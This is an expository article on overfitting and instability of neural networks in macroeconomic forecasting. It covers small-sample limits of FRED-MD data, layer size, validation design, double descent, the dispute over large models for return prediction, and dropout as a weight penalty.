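# Overfitting and instability of neural networks in macroeconomic forecasting, and how validation design affects reliability

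## Macroeconomic data, neural networks and the three samples

Macroeconomic forecasting predicts economy-wide quantities such as inflation, unemployment and gross domestic product (GDP), and has long relied mainly on linear statistical models. A neural network is a more flexible mathematical function with many adjustable coefficients, which a computer fits to past data. It can reproduce relations that a straight line cannot, such as a rise in interest rates that does little damage in ordinary times but a great deal when debts are high. Because it is so flexible, a network can also overfit, meaning that it matches accidents of the past that will not recur, and its forecasts can shift when the forecaster changes a technical detail unrelated to the economy. Large datasets limit both problems in fields with millions of examples, but a macroeconomist has only a few hundred months or quarters of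 data from a single economy.

### The forecasting task

The target is the variable to predict, for instance the US unemployment rate. The predictors are the series from which the forecaster predicts it, usually including the target's own past. The forecast origin is the date at which the forecaster makes the forecast, using only data up to then, and the forecast horizon is the number of periods between the origin and the date forecast. A forecast made in June 2026 of the unemployment rate in June 2027 has a horizon of twelve months. With t for the origin and h for the horizon, the general model is

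y(t+h) = G(x(t)) + e(t+h)

where x(t) holds the predictors, G is an unknown function and e is the part of the target that the predictors cannot explain. Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas (2023), in *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting*, define the goal as the forecasting rule with the smallest expected loss. If the loss is the squared error, the best possible rule is the average value of the target given the predictors.

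Machine-learning studies mostly forecast directly, fitting a separate function for each horizon instead of forecasting one month ahead and feeding the result back in until they reach the twelfth month. For a series that grows over time, such as industrial production, *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2020) forecasts the average growth rate over the whole horizon h, (1/h) · ln(Y(t+h)/Y(t)).

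### How much data there is

The most popular dataset for this work is FRED-MD, a public file of monthly US series. McCracken and Ng (2015) built it with the data desk of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis so that researchers would not each have to compile their own. It began with 134 series running from January 1959, covering output and income, the labor market, housing, consumption and orders, money and credit, interest and exchange rates, prices, and the stock market. Because agencies redefine and discontinue series, 19 series in the first version needed splicing or other adjustment, and McCracken and Ng had to drop four to get a panel without gaps from 1960.

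The number of series has hardly changed since. Paranhos (2021), in *Predicting Inflation with Neural Networks*, used 128 series with 730 months each, up to October 2019. Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026), in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, used 127 series up to October 2025, or about 800 months. GDP is published only quarterly, so it has 267 quarters over the same span. McCracken and Ng (2021) describe a companion database for quarterly work in *FRED-QD*.

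The resulting table has many columns for its number of rows. Forecasters usually add several past values of every series, and four lags of 128 series make 512 predictors for fewer than 800 rows. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* that "Big Data" in macroeconomics means a model that is complex relative to the number of observations, and that even a linear regression can overfit in that case.

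Recessions, the events that forecasters would most like to predict, are scarcer still. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) keeps the standard chronology of US business cycles. Under the convention in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, a recession runs from the month after the peak through the month of the trough. By this convention, the nine US recessions since 1960 cover 95 months, and the pandemic recession of 2020 lasted only two. Nine recessions are also hard to divide between the data used to fit a model and the data used to check it.

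### Why the count overstates the information

Successive months resemble each other. If unemployment was 4 percent in May, the June figure brings little news. Statisticians express this as an effective number of observations: the number of independent observations that would pin down the mean of the series equally well. Zięba (2010), in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, sets out the derivation. The mean of n independent observations with variance σ² has variance σ²/n. If the observations are correlated, the variance of the mean is instead

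(σ²/n) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρ(k)]

where ρ(k) is the correlation between observations k periods apart and the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. The bracket is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance, so n divided by the bracket is the effective number. In a first-order autoregressive series each value equals r times the previous one plus fresh noise, and ρ(k) is r to the power k. For a long series the sum approaches r/(1 − r), the bracket becomes (1 + r)/(1 − r), and the effective number is roughly

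n(1 − r)/(1 + r).

Sixty years of monthly data with r = 0.9 are equivalent to 720 × 0.1/1.9, or about 38, independent observations. Sampling the same series quarterly gives 240 observations with a correlation of 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the formula again gives about 38. Zięba shows that, in general, sampling more often over a fixed period cannot raise the effective number of observations above a ceiling. NCL, a programming language for climate data, uses the same formula in its *equiv_sample_size* function when r is positive and the series has at least 50 values. In the documentation's examples, 200 observations are equivalent to 34 independent ones when r is about 0.70, and to 156 when r is about 0.12.

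Forecasters usually convert trending series into changes or growth rates, which lowers r, the correlation between neighboring observations. Long horizons raise it again because the observations overlap. If the average growth rate over the next twelve months is computed every month, each value shares eleven of its twelve months with its neighbor. For n observations of a moving average over m independent values, Zięba gives an effective sample size of about n/m. So 720 overlapping twelve-month growth rates are equivalent to about 60 independent ones, even if monthly growth is independent from month to month.

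All of this concerns estimating a mean, so it is only a guide for a network, whose weights depend on how the predictors and the forecast errors move together. If the target's own past values account for most of its persistence and the remaining errors are close to independent, the loss of information is smaller than the formula suggests. But the network still has only nine recessions from which to learn anything specific to recessions, however many months the sample covers.

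### Feed-forward and recurrent networks

In a feed-forward network the data pass once from input to output, through layers of nodes. The layers in between are the hidden layers. Cook and Smalter Hall (2017), in *Macroeconomic Indicator Forecasting with Deep Neural Networks*, who forecast US unemployment with four types of network, describe the node as the basic unit: it takes a weighted sum of its inputs and puts the result through a fixed function. With one hidden layer, the whole network is

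ŷ(t+h) = b₂ + W₂ · g(W₁x(t) + b₁)

where ŷ is the forecast, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. The function g is now most often the rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without g the formula would collapse into an ordinary linear regression. Deeper networks repeat the inner step, with the output of one hidden layer as the input of the next. A forecaster who wants to use the past twelve months has to put all twelve into x(t) side by side, and W₁ grows to match.

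A recurrent network processes the months in sequence. It carries forward a short list of numbers, the hidden state f, and updates it at every step s:

f(s) = g(Wz(s) + Uf(s−1) + b)

Here z(s) holds the predictors for that month alone, and g is typically an S-shaped function. After the last month in the input window, a linear formula turns the state into a forecast. The same W, U and b apply at every step, so, as Paranhos notes, a longer window adds no weights.

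Backpropagation trains a recurrent network by tracing the forecast error backward through the time steps and calculating how much each weight contributed to it. The backpropagation horizon is the number of past steps through which training carries this error signal, and in most macroeconomic studies it equals the length of the input window. In a plain recurrent network, each step back multiplies the signal by factors that are usually below one, so the signal tends to shrink and distant months have almost no influence on the weights. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps from earlier steps. The gates let old information carry over by addition instead of repeated multiplication, so the signal lasts longer.

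### Weights, settings and the three samples

The weights are the numbers inside a network, including the constants b, that training adjusts to fit the data. Training starts from random values and changes the weights little by little in the direction that reduces the average squared error. A setting, or hyperparameter, is a choice fixed before training, such as the number of hidden layers, the layer size (the number of nodes in a hidden layer), the number of lags or the strength of any penalty on large weights. The dropout rate is also a setting. Dropout switches off randomly chosen nodes during training to limit overfitting. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of the failure to forecast the inflation of 2021, uses a network with three hidden layers of 400 nodes and a dropout rate of 0.2. Training runs for at most 500 passes through the data and ends early after 20 passes without improvement.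 Paranhos instead searches over a grid of candidate values for the number of layers, nodes and lags.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues split the forecast error into three parts. The approximation error arises when the chosen type of function cannot match the true relation. The estimation error arises because the forecaster has to fit that function on limited data. The rest is noise that no model can remove. A larger network lowers the approximation error but, with the same data, tends to raise the estimation error. A network with more weights than observations can fit the past almost perfectly, "with disastrous performance out-of-sample", as Swanson and White (1996) put it in *A Model Selection Approach to Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting*.

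A close fit to the past is therefore poor evidence of a good forecast, so forecasters divide the history into three samples. They fit the weights on the training sample. On the validation sample, they compare networks trained under different settings and keep the best. They use the test sample only to measure the chosen model's accuracy. It has to be separate because the best of fifty settings owes part of its validation score to luck, so that score overstates its accuracy. Chi and colleagues observe that econometricians had long used held-out data to compare finished models, and that machine learning extended the practice to choosing settings and network design. Because the data cover so few months, forecasters use several competing ways to split them, which differ in whether the training data may come from after the validation data.

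Researchers normally produce the test results through a pseudo-out-of-sample exercise, which simulates past forecasts using only the data from before each one. They set the forecast origin at a past date, fit the model on data up to that date, record its forecast error, then move the origin forward one period and repeat. Swanson and White did this for 45 quarters, from the third quarter of 1982 to the third quarter of 1993.

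Look-ahead bias overstates forecast accuracy by using information that was not available at the forecast origin, and it can enter through routine data preparation. Paranhos rescales every series to lie between −1 and 1 using only the in-sample data, because the range of the full history would reveal future extremes. Data revisions are harder to deal with. Agencies correct their figures for years, so today's file differs from what a forecaster had at the time. Babii and colleagues consider it crucial to use the data as they stood at each origin. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page offers past versions of both databases. Swanson and White had no such archive and went through every monthly issue of the *Survey of Current Business* from 1960 to 1993 to collect the first published figures. Many studies still use revised data, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not account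 for revisions.

### Measuring accuracy against a benchmark

The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE). For P forecasts in the test sample,

RMSE = √[(1/P) Σ (y − ŷ)²].

Squaring gives large errors a heavy weight, so a few crisis months can dominate an RMSE computed over several decades. The relative RMSE is a model's RMSE divided by a benchmark's. A value below 1 means the model is more accurate than the benchmark, and 0.95 means its RMSE is 5 percent smaller. Theil's U, which Swanson and White report, is a relative RMSE whose benchmark is a forecast of no change.

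A low ratio can reflect a good model or a weak benchmark, so the choice of benchmark matters. An autoregression uses linear regression to predict the target from its own recent values. A factor model condenses the hundred or so predictors into a few common factors, usually weighted averages that capture most of their joint movement, and adds these to the autoregression. A random forest is a nonlinear benchmark that is not a neural network. It averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data.

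### Two kinds of instability

Instability across fits means that forecasts change when only the seed or a setting changes. The seed initializes the computer's random-number generator, which determines the network's starting weights. Paranhos traces the instability to the error function, which has more than one minimum, so training from a different start can end at different weights and produce different forecasts. Comparing forecasts across seeds measures this instability better than comparing weights, because different weights can produce the same forecasts. Kock and Teräsvirta note in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Variables Using Neural Network Models* that a network's parameters are not globally identified. Swapping two nodes in a hidden layer, for example, rearranges the weights but leaves every forecast unchanged.

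Instability over time means that the accuracy or ranking of models changes from one period to another. It can affect even a model that gives the same forecast for every seed, because policy, technology and the kinds of shock that hit the economy all change. Averaging over seeds therefore does not reduce it. Its severity seems to depend on the period and the method. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that the nonlinear methods they tested, which were not neural networks, helped most in times of high uncertainty, financial stress and collapsing house prices. Swanson and White found that their longest estimation windows nearly always beat the shorter ones, and took this as a sign that the relations between their variables had been fairly stable.

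### Early results and the return of interest

The neural forecasts of the 1990s gave little reason to abandon linear models. Swanson and White allowed networks of up to five hidden nodes for nine US variables and found little evidence that the nonlinearity helped; the networks had the lowest mean squared error only for net exports. Stock and Watson (1998), in *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*, ran 49 methods, including networks, on 215 monthly US series from 1959 to 1996. The best single method was an autoregression with a preliminary test for whether to model the series in levels or in changes. Interest returned with cheap computing, large datasets and ready-made software, but networks still showed no clear advantage. In the 2023 version of the inflation study, Paranhos calls their performance "competitive, but not outstanding", and Chi and colleagues found only limited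 gains from nonlinearity when they applied deep networks to unemployment.

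## Layer size: many weights and few observations

Paranhos notes that layer size has by far the largest influence on the number of weights in a network, so it largely determines the balance between approximation error and estimation error.

### Approximation error and estimation error

For a single forecast, the three-part division of the error by Goulet Coulombe and colleagues is

y(t+h) − Ĝ(x(t)) = [G(x(t)) − G*(x(t))] + [G*(x(t)) − Ĝ(x(t))] + e(t+h)

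where G is the true relation, Ĝ is the trained network, and G* is the closest match to G that any network of that size could achieve. The first bracket is the approximation error, which would remain even with unlimited data, the second is the estimation error, and the last term is noise.

A wider layer reduces the approximation error because each rectified linear node adds a possible bend to the forecast, at the point where its weighted sum turns positive. With one hidden layer, the forecast can therefore change slope at most four times as a single predictor rises if the layer has four nodes, and at most 128 times if it has 128. Four bends may be too few if unemployment responds to interest rates in a complicated way.

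But training has to locate every bend and set the slope on either side of it using the observations nearby. A bend that matters only in recessions has to be estimated from the 95 recession months since 1960. Nodes with no true bend to match will fit the noise, which raises the estimation error.

For a linear regression the cost has a simple formula. With n independent observations and k normally distributed predictors, estimating the coefficients adds about

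σ² · k/(n − k)

to the expected squared forecast error, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 130 predictors and 240 months, the addition is 1.2 times the noise variance, so estimation does more damage than the noise itself. With 768 months it falls to 0.2 times. Trained networks have no equally simple formula, because the forecast depends on the weights in a nonlinear way and because training may stop before it reaches the best fit. Forecasters also see only the total error and not its parts, so they have to judge layer size by comparing networks on held-out data.

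### How many weights the networks have

Paranhos gives formulas for the number of weights. For a feed-forward network with N series, L months of each, n nodes per hidden layer and Q hidden layers, the total is

(NL + 1)n + (Q − 1)(n + 1)n + (n + 1).

The first term counts the weights between the inputs and the first hidden layer, the second those between hidden layers, and the third those that lead to the forecast. The "+1" in each bracket stands for the constant. The first term grows in proportion to the layer size, and the second grows roughly with its square.

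Her largest network uses 48 months of each of 118 series, or 5,664 inputs. With three hidden layers of 128 nodes each, the three terms are 725,120, 33,024 and 129, which add up to 758,273 weights. About 96 percent of these weights connect the inputs to the first hidden layer. The dataset has 730 months, so the network has more than 1,000 weights for every month.

In an LSTM the formula becomes

4(Np + p² + p) + (p + 1)n + (Q − 1)(n + 1)n + (n + 1)

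where p is the number of values in the hidden state. The factor of four arises because the three gates and the update of the memory each have their own weights. L plays no part, as in any recurrent network. With 118 series, a hidden state of two values and four hidden layers of 128 nodes, the total is 968 + 384 + 49,536 + 129, or 51,017. Only 968 of these weights belong to the recurrent part. The other 50,049 form a feed-forward network that turns the two values of the hidden state into a forecast.

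For comparison, Paranhos also trained versions with four nodes per layer:

| Network | Series | Months of each | Weights with 128 nodes | Weights with 4 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, consumer prices only | 10 | 24 | 80,513 | 1,029 |
| Feed-forward, other macroeconomic series | 118 | 48 | 758,273 | 22,725 |
| LSTM, other macroeconomic series | 118 | 48 | 51,017 | 1,045 |
| LSTM, all series | 128 | 48 | 51,097 | 1,125 |
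| LSTM for macroeconomic series, joined to a feed-forward network for prices | 118 and 10 | 48 and 24 | 81,737 | 2,005 |

Two of the small totals need correction. The paper's text gives 1,125 weights for the small LSTM on macroeconomic series, but that is the total for the version with all 128 series. The figure of 22,725 is based on four hidden layers, although the large version of the same network has three. With three layers, the total would be 22,705.

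These counts can exaggerate how flexible a network is. The 50,049 feed-forward weights in the large LSTM define a function of only two numbers, so they are far less able to fit chance patterns in past data than the 725,120 weights that connect 5,664 inputs to the first layer of the large feed-forward network. Penalties on large weights restrict the network further without changing the count. A better measure of complexity would be based on how closely the network follows the training data.

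### Complexity and accuracy in unemployment forecasts

Chi and colleagues built such a measure. They forecast the monthly change in the US unemployment rate one month ahead from 130 predictors, with data starting in February 1960. Their networks have zero, one or two hidden layers of two, four or eight nodes. Even the largest is small, but by the formula above it has 1,129 weights, far more than the 240 months in the first training sample.

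The pseudo-out-of-sample exercise starts in January 1980 with a forecast for February, and the training sample grows by one month at each step. Forecasts for dates up to December 1999 form the validation sample, and those from 2000 onward form the test sample. The settings stay fixed after validation, but the weights still change every month.

The networks predict quantiles. The 0.95 quantile, for example, is the value that the outcome should stay below 95 percent of the time, so it describes the risk of a sharp rise in unemployment. To score a predicted quantile q at level τ, Chi and colleagues use the pinball loss:

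τ · max(y − q, 0) + (1 − τ) · max(q − y, 0).

At the median, where τ is 0.5, the quantile loss is half the absolute error. When τ is 0.95, an outcome above the predicted quantile adds nineteen times as much loss as an outcome the same distance below it.

They tried 40 penalty strengths and three slopes for the activation function, one of which makes the network linear. With the eight loss functions, the listed settings give 3 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 8, or 8,640 combinations. A footnote in the paper gives 11,520 because it multiplies by four where the list has three options.

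Comparing thousands of combinations one by one would be unwieldy, so they reduced layers, width, slope and penalty to a single complexity index:

r = (variance of the fitted forecasts) / (variance of the fitted forecasts without a penalty).

Both variances come from the training data up to January 1980. The index is 0 when the penalty flattens the forecast to a constant, and 1 when there is no penalty and the forecast follows the training data as closely as the network allows. For each value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, they picked the combination of settings with the nearest index.

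The table shows the results for the median forecast. The top row gives the loss of the constant forecast, and the other rows show how far each model's loss is above or below it. Negative numbers mean the model is more accurate than the constant forecast.

| Complexity index | Network, validation | Network, test | Linear, validation | Linear, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 60.82 | 54.04 | 60.82 | 54.04 |
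| 0.1 | −3.43 | −2.52 | −3.40 | −2.32 |
| 0.2 | −2.15 | −3.16 | −4.24 | −3.80 |
| 0.5 | +5.76 | +1.55 | −0.12 | +1.23 |
| 1.0 | +16.08 | +27.20 | +6.77 | +7.14 |

Chi and colleagues put the best index at about 0.1 to 0.3 across the quantiles in both samples. A forecaster who had chosen the complexity on data up to 1999 would therefore have chosen well for the next two decades. At the median, the gain is small. The network's best test result, −3.16, has a standard error of 2.54, so it could be due to chance. The predictors help more with the risk of a sharp rise in unemployment. At the 0.95 quantile and an index of 0.2, the network's test loss is 29 percent below that of the constant forecast. The network can also be more complex at upper quantiles, up to an index of about 0.4. This fits the division of the error into approximation and estimation error, since a flexible model removes more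 approximation error for the same estimation error when the predictors carry more information.

At full complexity, the network's median loss is higher than the constant forecast's by 26 percent in the validation sample and 50 percent in the test sample. The linear model's loss is also higher than the constant's, but only by 11 and 13 percent. The linear model therefore already overfits with the 130 predictors, and the network's hidden layers make the overfitting worse. The difference between the two models varies across quantiles. At the 0.95 quantile, their excess losses in the test sample are nearly equal (28.56 for the network and 27.09 for the linear model), and at the 0.10 quantile the linear model does worse.

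Layer size plays only a small part in this experiment. The widest layer has eight nodes, and a wide network with a strong penalty is equivalent on the index to a narrow one with a weak penalty. Chi and colleagues report that deeper networks with more nodes typically need a stronger penalty. Their results are good evidence that lightly restricted networks overfit, but they don't show whether a layer of 128 nodes would do worse than a layer of eight if each had a suitable penalty.

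### Large and small networks for inflation

Paranhos varied the layer size in networks that forecast monthly US consumer price index (CPI) inflation 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. She compared them with a benchmark autoregression over two test periods, May 1993 to July 2006 and August 2006 to October 2019. She retrained the networks every four years and averaged the forecasts of 1,400 networks with different starting weights, so her results are weak evidence of how a single large network would perform.

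For the feed-forward networks, she tried layers of 16, 32, 64 and 128 nodes with different numbers of layers and lags, and compared 64 combinations on the validation sample. The best combination had 128 nodes per layer, the largest size tested, so an even wider layer might have scored better. She then used 128 nodes in the LSTMs without testing other sizes, so the evidence for that choice is indirect. The small networks keep the other settings of the large ones but have four nodes per layer, a number she chose as arbitrarily small.

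The table shows the relative RMSE for the networks that use the 118 macroeconomic series:

| Network, nodes per layer | Test period | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 128 | 1993–2006 | 0.85 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, 4 | 1993–2006 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Feed-forward, 128 | 1993–2006 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
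| Feed-forward, 4 | 1993–2006 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| LSTM, 128 | 2006–2019 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| LSTM, 4 | 2006–2019 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Feed-forward, 128 | 2006–2019 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Feed-forward, 4 | 2006–2019 | 1.06 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

Paranhos concludes that the small networks are generally less accurate. The clearest exception is the LSTM at six months in the later period, where the small version has a relative RMSE of 0.89 and the large one 1.02. The recurrent part is the same size in both, so she attributes the gain entirely to the smaller feed-forward network on top of it.

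The advantage of the large networks is much weaker in the later period. Across all five network types and all five horizons, the large version has the lower RMSE in 19 of 25 comparisons for 1993–2006. For 2006–2019, the large version is more accurate in 12 and the small version in 10, with three ties. Paranhos repeated the exercise for inflation in personal consumption expenditures, another US price index. The large networks are more accurate in 17 of those 25 comparisons in the earlier period but only 8 in the later one, against 14 for the small networks. These counts are a rough guide, because the five networks share data and many of the differences in RMSE are only one or two hundredths.

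One possible reason for the change is that the validation sample used to choose the settings, May 1993 to July 2006, is also the first test period. The large networks were therefore tested on the same months that had favored their layer size. Paranhos repeated the validation with only data from before May 1993, and the best settings were very similar, so the overlap cannot be the whole explanation. Inflation was also more volatile after 2006. Still, the later period is the cleaner test of layer size, and neither size has a general advantage in it.

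The results also do not support a simple rule that more weights mean more overfitting. The feed-forward network on macroeconomic series has the most weights, yet it is the only network whose large version forecasts better than its small version at every horizon after 2006, for both measures of inflation. The first layer of its small version reduces 5,664 inputs to four numbers, which probably discards useful information. In the LSTM, the recurrent part condenses the inputs before they reach the layers whose size changes, so limiting those layers to four nodes loses less information.

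### Simulated series of realistic length

With real data, nobody knows the true relation that a network should find, so Berger (2025), in *Deep Learning and Econometric Time Series Analysis*, simulated series from a known linear process. In the main simulation, each value is the sum of 0.8 times the previous value, 0.1 times the previous shock, and new noise whose variance changes over time. The simulated series imitate daily stock returns, not macroeconomic data, but their length of 1,280 observations is not far from that of a long monthly series. Berger used 768 for training, 256 for validation and 256 for testing.

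Berger compared plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (a simpler variant of the LSTM), each with one to four layers of 5 to 100 nodes. In these networks, the layer size is the size of the hidden state, so the number of weights grows roughly with its square. An LSTM that receives one return per step has about 10,500 weights with one layer of 50 nodes and about 71,000 with four such layers.

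Widening a single LSTM layer from 25 to 100 nodes slightly reduced the lowest RMSE, from 0.3006 to 0.2887 in-sample (Berger's combined training and validation data) and from 0.3094 to 0.3053 in the test sample. With four layers of 50 nodes, the in-sample RMSE fell to 0.2066 but the test RMSE rose, which indicates overfitting. Berger gives this test RMSE as 0.3171 in the text and 0.3933 in a table, and both are higher than the single-layer test figures.

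A plain recurrent network with one layer of 50 nodes had an RMSE of 0.2534 on the test data, lower than that of every LSTM. The LSTMs' errors were still correlated from one day to the next, so they had missed part of a simple linear pattern despite their many weights. Excess flexibility was therefore only part of their problem; training also failed to find weights that fit the process well.

Berger selected the preferred networks partly by their test error, so this error is probably lower than it would be on new data. The networks also had a single input series, so the experiment did not test a wide layer that receives a hundred macroeconomic series at once. Most of the weights in the largest inflation network come from connecting that many inputs to a wide layer.

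### Double descent

The linear regression formula given earlier implies that estimation error grows without limit as the number of predictors k approaches the number of observations n. Most forecasters long took this as a reason to keep models small. Machine learning researchers have since found that the error can fall again once k is well above n, a pattern known as double descent.

Near k = n, only one set of coefficients fits the training data exactly, and it usually needs extreme values to reproduce the noise. When k is much larger, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit exactly. The usual method picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads the noise thinly over many small coefficients. In the simplest case the predictors are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If s² is the variance of the part of the target that they explain, the expected squared error beyond the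 noise is about

s²(1 − n/k) + σ² · n/(k − n) for k above n.

The first term is the signal the model misses, and the second is the noise it has fitted. The second term shrinks toward zero as k grows.

The large model's error can fall as predictors are added and still exceed that of a forecaster who ignores them and always forecasts the average. This constant forecast has an error of s² beyond the noise. The large model beats it only if s²/σ² exceeds k/(k − n), which is always more than 1, so the predictors would have to explain more than half of the target's variance. If they explain only 5 percent, the large model's error beyond the noise is about twenty times that of the constant forecast with twice as many predictors as observations, and still over a third higher with fifty times as many. In this case, adding predictors reduces the error but never produces a useful forecast unless the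 forecaster also adds a penalty.

Similar results exist for random feature models, a type of network in which the hidden layer's weights are fixed at random values and training adjusts only the weights from the hidden layer to the forecast. The layer size is the number of features. Laguerre (2026) explains in *Is sophistication a panacea?* that such a model can reach its lowest test error with many more features than observations, sometimes with almost no penalty. Researchers call this benign overfitting because the model fits the training data perfectly and still forecasts well.

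### The dispute over the "virtue of complexity"

The main argument for very large models in economics comes from stock returns. Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) proved in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that, under their assumptions, simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. They also reported evidence of this in the US stock market. In one experiment, they turned 15 predictors into as many as 12,000 random features and trained the model on only 12 months of data at a time, without a penalty. That is up to about 1,000 weights per month, nearly the same ratio as in the largest inflation network. A strategy that used the forecasts to decide how much to invest in the stock market performed well.

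Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, disputes that the model learned anything from those 12 months. When a regression has more predictors than observations and no penalty, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window. The weights depend on how closely the predictors in each past month resemble the predictors today. With thousands of random features, the similarity of two months is approximately

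exp(−(γ²/2) · d²)

where d is the distance between their original predictors and γ is a fixed scale. Most of the predictors change slowly, so the most recent months are nearly always the most similar and receive the largest weights. The forecast is then high after recent gains and low after recent losses, which makes it a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, the distances grow and the strategy invests less. This mixture happened to be profitable in the historical data.

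Nagel first tested this explanation by adding an artificial component to the returns so that gains tended to precede losses. A model that learned from its training data should have adapted, but Nagel's model still put positive weights on recent returns, and its risk-adjusted return was negative. Nagel then replaced the predictors with scrambled versions that kept their persistence and changing volatility but lost most of their information about returns. The strategy performed almost as well as before. These tests are strong evidence that the success with 12-month windows came from the persistence of the predictors and not from relations the model learned from the data.

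Other critics question how the gains from complexity were measured. Nagel cites Buncic's finding that accuracy no longer rises with complexity if the forecasts from different random features are averaged before they are scored. Kelly and Malamud replied that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model. Adding features may also stop helping beyond a certain point. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) repeats the original procedure with 12 observations and 600 features, on the grounds that the benefit of adding more vanishes above ten features per observation in theory and above fifty in practice.

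When a large model forecasts poorly, the cause may be large estimation error rather than a lack of signal. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses up to 20,000 random features to estimate a lower bound on how predictable a series is, as distinct from how well a model trained on limited data can predict it. A gap between the two is a reason to look for better methods, but it does not help a forecaster who has to use the data available now.

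### Which conditions macroeconomic data meet

Macroeconomic predictors are often as persistent as the predictors in the dispute over returns. Nagel's result about weighted averages holds for any unpenalized linear regression with more predictors than observations, so a similar effect could arise in macroeconomic forecasts. A large model may appear to have learned an economic relation when it mostly averages recent values of the target. That average can be a reasonable forecast for a slow-moving target such as inflation. Forecasters can guard against misreading the model in this way by including a simple recent average among the benchmarks. Converting the predictors to changes or growth rates also weakens the effect.

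With 60 years of data, a model can compare the present with earlier recessions as well as with the previous month. But Nagel warns that even several decades may be too short when a model has many predictors and allows for nonlinear relations among them.

Laguerre examines weak signals and changing relations between predictors and target. For random feature models, Laguerre derives a minimum penalty below which the model cannot beat a forecast of zero, however strong the signal. If these relations change after training, the model needs a stronger signal to beat that forecast. If the signal also weakens, the harm grows with the number of features. Stock returns are an extreme case of a weak signal, since predictors rarely explain more than 5 percent of their variance. Some macroeconomic targets are much easier to predict, but the monthly change in unemployment is not, at least at the median,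 where the best network of Chi and colleagues reduced the test loss by only 6 percent.

Many macroeconomic series rise and fall together with the business cycle, which favors large models because a few common movements carry much of the information. Chi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, with such data, a regression that penalizes large coefficients behaves much like a factor model. It can use all 130 predictors without having to learn 130 separate effects. The calculation with uncorrelated predictors is therefore too pessimistic for macroeconomic data, although it shows why a penalty matters.

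The experiments on unemployment and inflation also fall in different places on the double-descent curve. The unpenalized networks of Chi and colleagues have up to 1,129 weights for 240 to 768 months of data, which probably puts them close to the peak. Their poor results at full complexity do not rule out a second descent in much wider layers. Paranhos's largest network is far beyond the peak and forecast inflation reasonably well, but its training stopped after a fixed number of passes and its forecasts were averages over 1,400 networks. Both procedures limit overfitting, so its accuracy is not evidence that a single, unrestricted network of that size would be safe to use.

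## Dropout, weight penalties and early stopping

A forecaster can keep a large network instead of shrinking it, and restrain its training. The usual tools are dropout, a penalty on large weights, and early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted the past data as closely as it could.

### How dropout works

At each training step, dropout sets each node's output to 0 with probability p, the dropout rate, and divides the remaining outputs by 1 − p. The nodes to drop are drawn again at random for every step. With p = 0.2, about four-fifths of the nodes remain and each counts 1.25 times as much, so the layer's total output is the same on average as it would be without dropout. After training, the forecaster normally uses all the nodes and doesn't rescale their outputs.

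Németh and Hadházi (2024), in *Generating density nowcasts for U.S. GDP growth with deep learning*, give two explanations of why dropout limits overfitting. Any input to a node may be missing at the next training step, so training spreads the node's weights over all its inputs, making it less sensitive to noise in any one of them. Each random set of dropped nodes also leaves a thinner network, so the finished network resembles an average of many thinner networks that share their weights.

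### The penalty hidden in dropout

In linear regression the effect of dropout has an exact formula. Let the forecast be Σ βⱼxⱼ and apply the mask m to the predictors, so that the forecast during training is Σ βⱼxⱼmⱼ/(1 − p). Averaged over all masks, this equals the ordinary forecast. Each factor mⱼ/(1 − p) has variance p/(1 − p), so the masked forecast has variance [p/(1 − p)] Σ βⱼ²xⱼ². The expected squared error is the squared error of the average forecast plus this variance:

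(y − Σ βⱼxⱼ)² + [p/(1 − p)] Σ βⱼ²xⱼ².

The second term does not depend on the outcome y. It is a penalty on squared coefficients, each multiplied by the squared size of its predictor. Therefore, as Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) explain in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, dropout in linear regression is equivalent to ridge regression with every predictor first put on the same scale. Ridge regression adds a penalty on squared coefficients to least squares.

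If the predictors are standardized and uncorrelated, dropout multiplies each least-squares coefficient by 1 − p, where p is the dropout rate. If 130 predictors were instead copies of one series, a rate of 0.2 would shrink their combined effect by only 0.2 percent, because the effect is spread across many small coefficients. Dropout therefore mostly preserves what many series have in common, such as the business cycle, and shrinks effects that depend on a single series.

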